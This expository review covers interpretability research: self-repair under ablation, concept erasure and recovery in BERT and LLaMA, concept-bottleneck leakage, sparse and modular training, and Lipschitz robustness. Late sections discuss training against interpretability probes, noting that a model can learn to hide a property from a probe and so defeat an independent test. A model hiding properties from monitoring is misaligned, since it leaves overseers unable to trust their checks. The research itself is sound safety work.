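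This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't have caused its backup behaviour. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout because it trains a network to cope with missing units.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text in several model families by ablating single attention heads instead of whole layers. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the total effect, and ablating a head sometimes improved the model's prediction.

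Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies networks that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping, repeating or swapping layers could lower performance immediately, but later layers could then restore it. However, in one of the models, TabPFN 2.5, changes to early layers typically had lasting effects.

### Repair without a repair mechanism

Some self-repair is just arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a language model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating an important head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds,

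change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without rescaling it would fall by 0.5, so rescaling offsets 0.19 of the drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, although they regard this as a rough figure.

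They also traced self-repair to individual MLP neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause, inside attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose two tokens each carry the value 1 and have a weight of 0.5, while a third token carries 0 and has no weight. The output is 1. If a researcher blocks attention to one of the first two tokens, the other's weight rises to 1 and the output doesn't change. The researcher has to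 block both to see that the head depends on them.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but the rescaling result made them more cautious. Ablation can produce internal states that no real input would, and some repair may be a side effect of this.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from an opposition that was already present. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied the strength d of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (its value for the opposite answer), and measured how much later units contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of the 81 units they tested, the contribution was close to a straight line:

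E(d) = a + γd

For example, if a = 1 and γ = −3, a unit lowers the correct answer's score by 2 when the signal is normal and raises it by 1 when the signal is absent. An ablation compares only these two cases, so the unit seems to start compensating for the missing signal, although the same rule produces both effects.

Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative γ and so worked against the signal. But Ahmad and colleagues had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so this proportion may not hold for other units. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies used different tasks and measurement methods.

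### Each layer partly reverses the one before

In many language models, later layers counteract earlier ones even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 tokens of text to compare what each model's layers add to the residual stream. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two additions in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

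In five of the seven open model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), what neighbouring layers added to the stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that value, the second of two equally long additions cancels a fifth of the first. The similarity would be much closer to zero by chance, typically within about 0.016 for random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the opposition between neighbouring layers.

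The opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger and more widespread later.

To test whether a layer responds directly to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's addition by factors from 0 to 2 and fed the result to the next layer. The next layer opposed the addition almost in proportion to its size. When they removed the addition entirely, the next layer sometimes added something in the missing direction, much as in self-repair. This shows that the next layer's output depends on the earlier layer's addition, not just on an input the two layers share.

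They also measured how the next layer responds to small changes in particular directions. If a small change v causes the next layer to add λv, the stream ends up with (1 + λ)v. The change disappears if λ is −1 and grows by half if λ is 0.5. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the values of λ for the strongest directions in the earlier layer's addition clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancelled some directions and amplified others. However, the fifty directions examined in each case made up just over 15% of the variance of the addition, so most of it remains unexplained.

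Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer uses context to remove the wrong ones. For example, when a model reads the last part of "1,808,202", one layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove those that don't fit. Consistent with this, corrections were more common on numbers and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and towards the end of long texts.

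They did not test this explanation directly. Doing so would require identifying the cancelled features and checking whether they were wrong in context. Another possible explanation is normalisation. Each part of a layer usually reads a rescaled copy of the stream, which carries no information about the stream's length, so a layer might add too much and the next layer might remove the excess. This can't be the whole cause, because Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise differently and still show the effect. Removing excess also wouldn't explain why some directions are amplified.

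### Erasing a concept from one layer

Ablation removes everything that a component outputs. Linear concept erasure aims to remove only what a linear classifier could use to predict one property, such as a word's part of speech. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive a formula for this:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁻¹ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x leaves every class with the same average representation. Belrose and colleagues prove that, for the usual kinds of loss, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the representation if and only if these averages are equal. They also prove that, among linear edits that make the averages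 equal, theirs changes the representation least on average.

The concept can still be present in a nonlinear form. Suppose a unit's activation is −2 or 2 for nouns and −1 or 1 for other words, with either sign equally likely. The average is 0 for both groups, so a linear probe trained in the usual way would give the unit zero weight. But the absolute value is always 2 for nouns and 1 for other words, and a later layer can compute it with two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

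Erasing one feature can also damage others. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small autoencoders in which features A and B pointed in opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE roughly doubled the error in reconstructing A.

### Do later layers recover the concept?

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used an earlier erasure method to find out which properties BERT relies on. Amnesic probing works like this:

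1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a representation.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, then train another probe. Repeat until a probe does little better than always guessing the most common label.
3. Feed the edited representation to the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words.
4. Compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

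They first edited the final representations of words that BERT could see in its input. Erasing the part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this property did not lower word-prediction accuracy, so BERT's final word prediction did not appear to rely on it.

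Elazar and colleagues then erased properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers above. When BERT could see the word, later layers recovered much of the part-of-speech information. The new probes' accuracy was only about 6 to 13 points below normal after erasure in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below normal after erasure in higher layers.

The pattern was different when BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context. After erasure at the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with about 32% for always guessing the most common label. A likely reason is that later layers can usually recover a visible word's part of speech from the word's other features, but have less information to use when the word is hidden.

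### Erasing it from every layer

Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent this recovery with concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the input to every transformer layer. They fitted the erasers in order:

1. Fit an eraser to the first layer's input and apply it.
2. Run the edited input through the layer.
3. Fit the next eraser to the activations that result, and continue upwards.

The order matters because each edit changes the activations in later layers. If the trainer fitted every eraser to the original network and then switched them all on, the later erasers would be fitted to activations that no longer occur and could fail to remove some of the concept.

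The table shows how scrubbing part-of-speech information affected two families of language models. The loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The control removed as many directions at each layer as the scrubbing did, but picked them at random. The last column shows the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without context.

| Model | Original | Random directions removed | Part of speech scrubbed | Frequency only |
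|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing at least doubled the loss in every model, and three of the Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline. Removing random directions did little harm, so the number of directions removed can't explain the damage. But the directions that encode part of speech may carry other useful information too. An older method, which also removes all the linear information about the concept but makes larger edits, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, so the damage depends partly on how much other information the method removes.

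In a separate experiment, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to one layer of BERT at a time. Editing the lower layers had only a mild effect on word prediction, while editing layer 11 of 12 reduced accuracy the most. Recovery by later layers could explain why early edits had so little effect. It is harder to tell how much of the extra damage from scrubbing comes from blocking recovery, because the models were different and the effects of many edits add up.

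### Three ways an effect can return

Information can go around the edited component. An ablated attention head stops adding its output, but whatever it read is still in the residual stream, where a later head can read it. Rushing and Nanda describe heads in GPT-2 that copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and later "backup" heads that take over when researchers ablate the original ones. When they gave the backup heads the input that the original heads normally receive, the backup heads began copying names too. Finding no trace of a concept in one layer's output is therefore weak evidence that later layers lack it. A tester would also need to examine the rest of the residual stream at that depth, at every token position.

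Later layers can also reconstruct the concept from correlated features. This probably explains most of the recovery in BERT, because Elazar and colleagues edited the whole representation of every token except a few special markers, so little information could bypass the edit. A probe can then fail at the edited layer but succeed a few layers later, so testers need to train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the later layers.

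Rescaling restores some of the output without bringing back any information. A test of the edited layer may correctly show that the concept is gone, while the final prediction hardly changes. This small change does not show that the ablated component was unimportant. Researchers can check whether rescaling masked the component's effect by keeping the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation. Neurons that stop opposing a signal once it disappears can also mask the effect, and ruling this out requires holding their outputs fixed as well.

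## Do interpretability constraints on a layer survive the training of the rest?

When a designer imposes a property on a layer during training, the other layers are still learning and can adapt to it, whereas a researcher who edits a finished network works with fixed weights. Experiments have found two such adaptations. The other layers may exploit leakage, which is information that a constrained representation carries beyond the content of its labels. Or the network may come to rely on the imposed feature and drop its own copies of it, which is called consolidation.

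### One layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model forces one layer to predict concepts that people have labelled, and the later layers receive only those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is red. If a doctor sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can correct that prediction and the later layers will recompute the grade.

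Let g be the part of the network that predicts the concepts, and f the part that predicts the final answer from them. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

1. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts.
2. Sequential training fits g to the concept labels, fixes it, and then trains f on g's outputs.
3. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

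Sequential training is greedy training with the concept labels as the local objective. Joint training approaches sequential training when λ is very large and ordinary end-to-end training when λ is close to zero. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error in a grade from 0 to 3.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | X-ray grade error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
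| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| End to end, without concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) | 0.441 |

Greedy training performed no worse than the ordinary network on the X-rays, but it was 6.8 points behind on the birds. Joint training recovered 4.4 of those points because it could adjust the concept layer to suit the final task.

The bottleneck did change what the networks relied on. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models.

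Correcting the concepts by hand tests whether the later layers use them as labelled. For the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, because its later layers had learned from true concepts. But in a joint X-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, because the later layers had learned to use a version of the concepts that no longer matched the labels.

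### How a concept score leaks

Most concept layers output a score rather than a yes or no, and the exact score can carry extra information. Suppose there are four equally common species and one concept, "red wing". The layer gives the two species with red wings scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and gives the other two 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct. The true label only splits the species into two pairs, which is 1 bit of information, but the score identifies the species exactly, which is 2 bits. Someone who sees only a "yes" for "red wing" can't tell that the score also distinguishes the two red-winged species.

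This kind of coding lowers the error in the final answer, so joint training rewards it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that a jointly trained model learned information about the answer in the layers before the concept layer. The paper concluded that independent training might be the only version that meets all three of its criteria for concept bottleneck models.

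Sequential training removes the incentive for leakage, since the concept layer is finished before the task begins. But in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) still found leakage. They trained a concept layer to answer "is this a 4?" and "is this a 5?" on handwritten digits, using a data set with no 4s or 5s in it. They then fixed the layer and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the layer's two scores. Accuracy was 69%, although it should have been 50%, because the true answer to both questions is always "no" and so doesn't help with this task.

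This happens because a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9, for instance, looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The "is it a 4?" score closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and an image's position along that direction is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues saw the same effect with meaningless concepts defined by random planes through the space of images, and the effect grew with the number of concepts. Greedy training stops the task from shaping the concept layer, but the layer's scores still contain other information about the image, which the later layers learn to use.

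Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave its concept layer units for only two of the numbers. They measured how often the model ranked a random example where the answer was yes above a random one where it was no. A model using only the true labels of the two concepts can score 0.875, but the jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its two units also carried information about the third number. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit didn't help, because that unit did not reliably come to represent the missing concept.

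*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the task from extra information about other concepts. The two-unit model had both kinds.

A concept unit can also predict its label from the wrong evidence. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the "leg colour" unit, none of their methods picked out the bird's legs, even with independent training. This may be partly because the data set gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network can get them all right by recognising the species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that models trained on labels for individual images should not be assumed to have the same fault without separate tests.

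### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats leakage as impossible by definition when a model's concepts are rounded and trained separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. A single rounded unit carries at most 1 bit, but ten can distinguish 1,024 groups of inputs. The layer's mistakes can also be informative. If it often mistakes 9s for 4s, a wrong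 "yes" to "Is this a 4?" is evidence that the digit is odd.

Restricting the scores can also reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a joint bird model whose upper part received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unlimited raw scores. Manual corrections then worked better, but the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise that reduces leakage and trains the upper part on the same kind of input it will later receive. The digit experiment shows that some leakage can remain.

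Making the concept units uncorrelated is not enough either, because nonlinear relationships between them can remain, as they can after linear concept erasure. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with uncorrelated concept representations and could still predict each concept from the units meant for the others.

Another remedy sends the missing information through a separate path, called a side channel, so that the concept units don't have to carry it. The later layers may then ignore the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured this by replacing the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which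 the concepts are sufficient.

Debot and Marra then penalised the difference between predictions made with and without the side channel. On the addition task, models with a flexible upper part stopped relying on the side channel and stayed accurate. On photographs of celebrities, a model with a linear upper part scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and its largest weights moved from the side channel to named concepts such as grey hair. On addition, the linear model could be either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because a linear layer can't compute the necessary combinations of concepts and the side channel has to supply them. So whether a constraint on one layer holds can depend on what the layer above it can compute.

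### Making neurons easier to read

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried a constraint that needs no labels. They replaced the activation function in the MLPs of a language model with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values. For inputs of 3, 1 and 0, the shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of 2.5, 0.1 and 0. For inputs of 1, 1 and 1, each output is 0.33. A feature represented by a single neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over many neurons shrinks.

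According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), more neurons responded to a single understandable concept with SoLU, and the model predicted text as well as before. The model maintained this performance only because the researchers had added a normalisation step after SoLU. This step rescales the outputs, which can enlarge the small values that SoLU has just reduced. So although the readable neurons were a real gain, features spread over many neurons may still have reached the later layers in a form that is hard to see.

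### Flags that a model came to use

These results might suggest that a network with any freedom will work around an imposed feature. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, found a case where it did the opposite. They took Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, and set aside 16 of the 3,072 numbers in its residual stream as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag had to be high when the text being written called for its concept, and near zero otherwise. This applied in all 32 layers. Training had two stages:

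1. The researchers wrote the correct flag values into every layer while the model learned to predict text.
2. They stopped supplying the values and added a loss for the squared difference between the model's own flags and the correct ones. They gradually increased the weight of this loss.

The flags controlled what the model wrote, even though 3,056 dimensions remained free and it could have set the flags correctly without otherwise using them. When asked for a funny story, the model wrote about a dog if the dog and animal flags were forced on, and about an owl and a squirrel if the animal flag was on and the dog flag was off. With the dog, animal and programming flags all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code.

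Ye and Cui also tested whether the model had kept its own copies of the concepts. They trained linear probes on layer 10 of the original model and then on the 3,056 free dimensions of the new one.

| Concept | Original model | New model, without the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
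| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The finance result suggests that the extra training alone did not cause the drop. But much of the information remained, especially for programming, and the probes tested only for linear forms of the concepts in one layer. Later layers can sometimes rebuild a concept from what is left, as the erasure experiments on BERT showed.

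Ye and Cui's explanation is that a second copy of a concept wastes space the model could use for something else. In support, they found that reserving more dimensions did more harm. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 with 128.

The first training stage may matter at least as much. In that stage, the flags described the text the model was about to write, so they often gave it information the prompt did not contain. If the prompt asks only for a funny story, a flag indicating that the story is about dogs makes the next words much easier to predict. Training therefore directly rewarded using the flags before the model had to produce them. A run without the first stage would show how much of the model's reliance on the flags came from that stage. The study also covers one model and five broad concepts, with about 100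 million tokens of synthetic text, so it's unclear whether subtler concepts would behave the same way.

### Reserving a place for a concept

Putting a concept in a chosen place does not keep other information out. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders to reproduce colours through a layer of four or five units. They labelled fewer than 0.1% of the training examples as red and added a loss that pulled those examples towards the first unit. This was enough to organise the layer. Removing the red direction from the activations spoiled the reproduction of red but not of the other colours tested.

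Fraser and Wielopolski then deleted the first unit's weights, which should also have removed only red. In the four-unit network they examined, the deletion damaged cyan as badly as red, because the network had been using the same unit for cyan, red's opposite. To fix this, they added a loss that pushed all examples away from the red unit, so that only the labelled ones were drawn back. In the best such network, deletion removed red and spared cyan. That network also had a fifth unit and an extra hidden layer on each side, so the new loss may not fully explain the improvement. The results also varied more between runs. Everything in these autoencoders has to pass through the constrained layer, and Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether a transformer could bypass an anchored concept through its residual connections.

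### Constraining every weight matrix

A constraint is harder to work around when it applies throughout the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

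To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average output. At the same training loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models.

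The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on a new input is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

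Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several units. Some units also carry information in how active they are, as the bracket signal does, so knowing that a unit is on is not enough to know everything it passes along. Concept scores likewise leak information through their exact values.

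Because sparse models are inefficient, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP block that translates activations between the two models in both directions. Training rewards the pair for matching the dense model's predictions, even when a run switches between the models partway through. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The method doesn't constrain the dense model at all, though these first results come from a model with four layers.

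Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the sparse models without choosing tasks in advance. For each weight in a random sample from the MLPs, they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters, such as "the word is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, then only where it doesn't. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second.
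4. Test the best rule on ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so sparsity seems to make the difference. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model failed the strict test. Some may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since the rules describe only nearby words. A passing rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a range of 12% to 31% in their summary, which is more generous than the strict figures.

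In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues used a milder constraint. They divided a layer's units into groups and rewarded the network for keeping its weights within groups. In an image classifier with four groups, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for recognising deer. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 with the same reward on its MLP weights, one or two groups were enough for most predictions, while an ordinary version often needed three or four. GPT-2's attention layers and residual stream can still mix information from different groups.

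### An interpretable network built greedily

A sequential concept bottleneck is greedy at only one boundary. Wu and Magdon-Ismail (2016), in *Node-By-Node Greedy Deep Learning for Interpretable Features*, trained a network greedily one unit at a time. They suspected that units trained together mix several features because each can compensate for the others' oddities. Their method trains each unit on its own share of the data and then fixes it. The next unit learns to add what the earlier ones are missing, and a setting controls how strongly the earlier units' output counts.

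On handwritten digits, the incoming weights of the first-layer units looked like recognisable digits, while those of units trained a whole layer at a time looked more like noise. Without labels, test accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary layer-by-layer pretraining. With labels, it was 92.3%, compared with 93.9%. Pretraining was about seven times faster than the ordinary method without labels and nearly four times faster with them.

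This is limited evidence that greedy training can produce readable features. Wu and Magdon-Ismail judged readability by eye, from nine first-layer units per method, and the largest network had three hidden layers. After pretraining, they trained all the weights together for 20 passes. This last phase is the part of the experiment most relevant to whether a constraint lasts, but they presented the pictures as features from pretraining, so it isn't clear how much of the features' clarity survived it.

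### Should interpretability tools guide training?

With the methods above, developers decide in advance what a layer should represent. They could instead use interpretability tools to watch what a model is learning and steer it during training. The interpretability company Goodfire makes the case for this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In one of its examples, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang, and so learns both maths and slang. Goodfire breaks the gradient into parts that correspond to named features, which would let a developer, or another model, keep the maths and reject the slang.

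The obvious way to keep a model from learning slang is to delete the slang part of every gradient. According to Goodfire, this fails because slang still lowers the training loss, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire's main principle is therefore to change what training rewards rather than block parts of the gradient. Goodfire says it has algorithms that can do this, but the essay doesn't demonstrate them.

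Training against a probe can teach a model to hide a property from the probe instead of removing it, which is the main worry about such methods. To avoid this, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model and uses the result as a reward. The model in training can't change how the frozen copy represents text, though it might still find wording that misleads the copy. Goodfire reports that this method reduced false statements over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. LayerLock used frozen layers in a similar way, to stop a network from making its own targets trivial.

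Others would rather keep interpretability tools out of training, so that the tools remain an independent test. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of training runs produce a sound model, 15% produce one with a fault that the test can detect, and 5% produce one with a fault that it can't. A developer who discards every model that fails and starts again will end up with a faulty one about 5.9% of the time (5 in 85). Training on the test's signal could reduce this to 5% by correcting all the detectable faults. But if it makes more than one in 17 of those faults undetectable instead of correcting them, the developer would do better to keep the test separate. In practice, starting again may be too expensive, which strengthens the case for training on the signal.

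Goodfire accepts that this is a real tension and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training could use fast tools, and slower, more thorough ones could examine the finished model. This works only if the two sets fail in different ways. Goodfire acknowledges that many of today's most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent features, so if one tool gives wrong results for a model, the rest might too.

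### What favours leakage or consolidation

Leakage is most likely when the labels omit something the task needs and the constrained units can take many different values. Joint training makes it worse, but it can occur even when no error signal reaches the constrained layer, so blocking gradients is not enough to prevent it. Rounding the units' values limits how much information each can carry, and a more complete set of concepts leaves less useful information to leak to later layers.

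Consolidation seems to require a feature that is useful for the task, not just correctly labelled. It also helps if the feature is reliable and available throughout the network from early in training, so that later layers learn to use it before they have to help produce it. Ye and Cui's flags had all these advantages. The side channels that Debot and Marra studied could carry whatever the final answer required, and the networks came to rely on them instead of the concepts.

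The two outcomes can also occur together, since a network may depend on an imposed feature and still store extra information in its exact value. Ye and Cui tested whether the free dimensions still held information about the five concepts, but not whether other information had entered the flags. One way to find out would be to round the flags to fixed "on" and "off" values during normal use and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

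## Can safety properties be built in one layer at a time?

Some safety properties can be built in one layer at a time. If no layer in a chain can amplify a small change in its input, the whole chain can't either, whatever else the layers learn. Other properties, such as refusing dangerous requests, are properties of the whole network's behaviour, and there is no comparable rule for deriving them from properties of single layers. Researchers have still tried to protect or shape such behaviour by restricting chosen parts of a network during training, with some success.

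### A limit that multiplies

A layer f is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The bars stand for length, so L limits how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The smallest valid L for a weight matrix is its largest singular value, and for ReLU it is 1. The limits multiply when layers are chained. Twenty layers with a limit of 1.1 each can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. With a limit of 0.9 the factor is at most about 0.12, and with a limit of 1 it is at most 1.

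This matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, often invisible change that makes a classifier give a different answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a known limit can rule such changes out. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. If M is the gap between the top two scores and L is the limit for the whole network, no change to the input shorter than

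M / (√2 × L)

can alter the answer. The √2 is there because one score can fall while the other rises. With a gap of 2, the safe distance is 1.41 when L is 1, but only 0.21 when L is 6.7. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

A large gap between the top two class scores doesn't show that a prediction is robust unless there is a known limit on how fast the scores can change with the input. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer residual network had a gap of 10.2, yet a change to the image of length 0.07 removed it. A 1-Lipschitz network was guaranteed to keep its prediction on the same image for any change shorter than 0.24.

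A trainer can encourage the limit with a penalty on each weight matrix, but the penalty competes with the task loss, so the limit holds only approximately. A stricter method computes the weights from free parameters with a formula that always satisfies the limit, such as dividing a matrix by its largest singular value. Gradient descent can then change the parameters freely without breaking the limit. Later layers can adapt to a constrained layer only within their own limits, so their adaptation can't undo the guarantee.

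The product of the layers' limits often overstates how much the whole network can stretch distances. For example, a network can compute the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the final sum can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although the absolute value never stretches distances. If a designer holds both layers to a limit of 1, this construction can produce only half the absolute value. A rule for each layer can therefore exclude networks that meet the requirement as a whole.

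Skip connections can solve this problem, but the designer has to limit how much the whole sum x + F(x) stretches distances, not just F. If F is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can still double a distance, and twenty such blocks could stretch it by a factor of about a million. One type of layer that Brau and colleagues describe avoids this by subtracting. In its simplest form it computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and never stretches a distance. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

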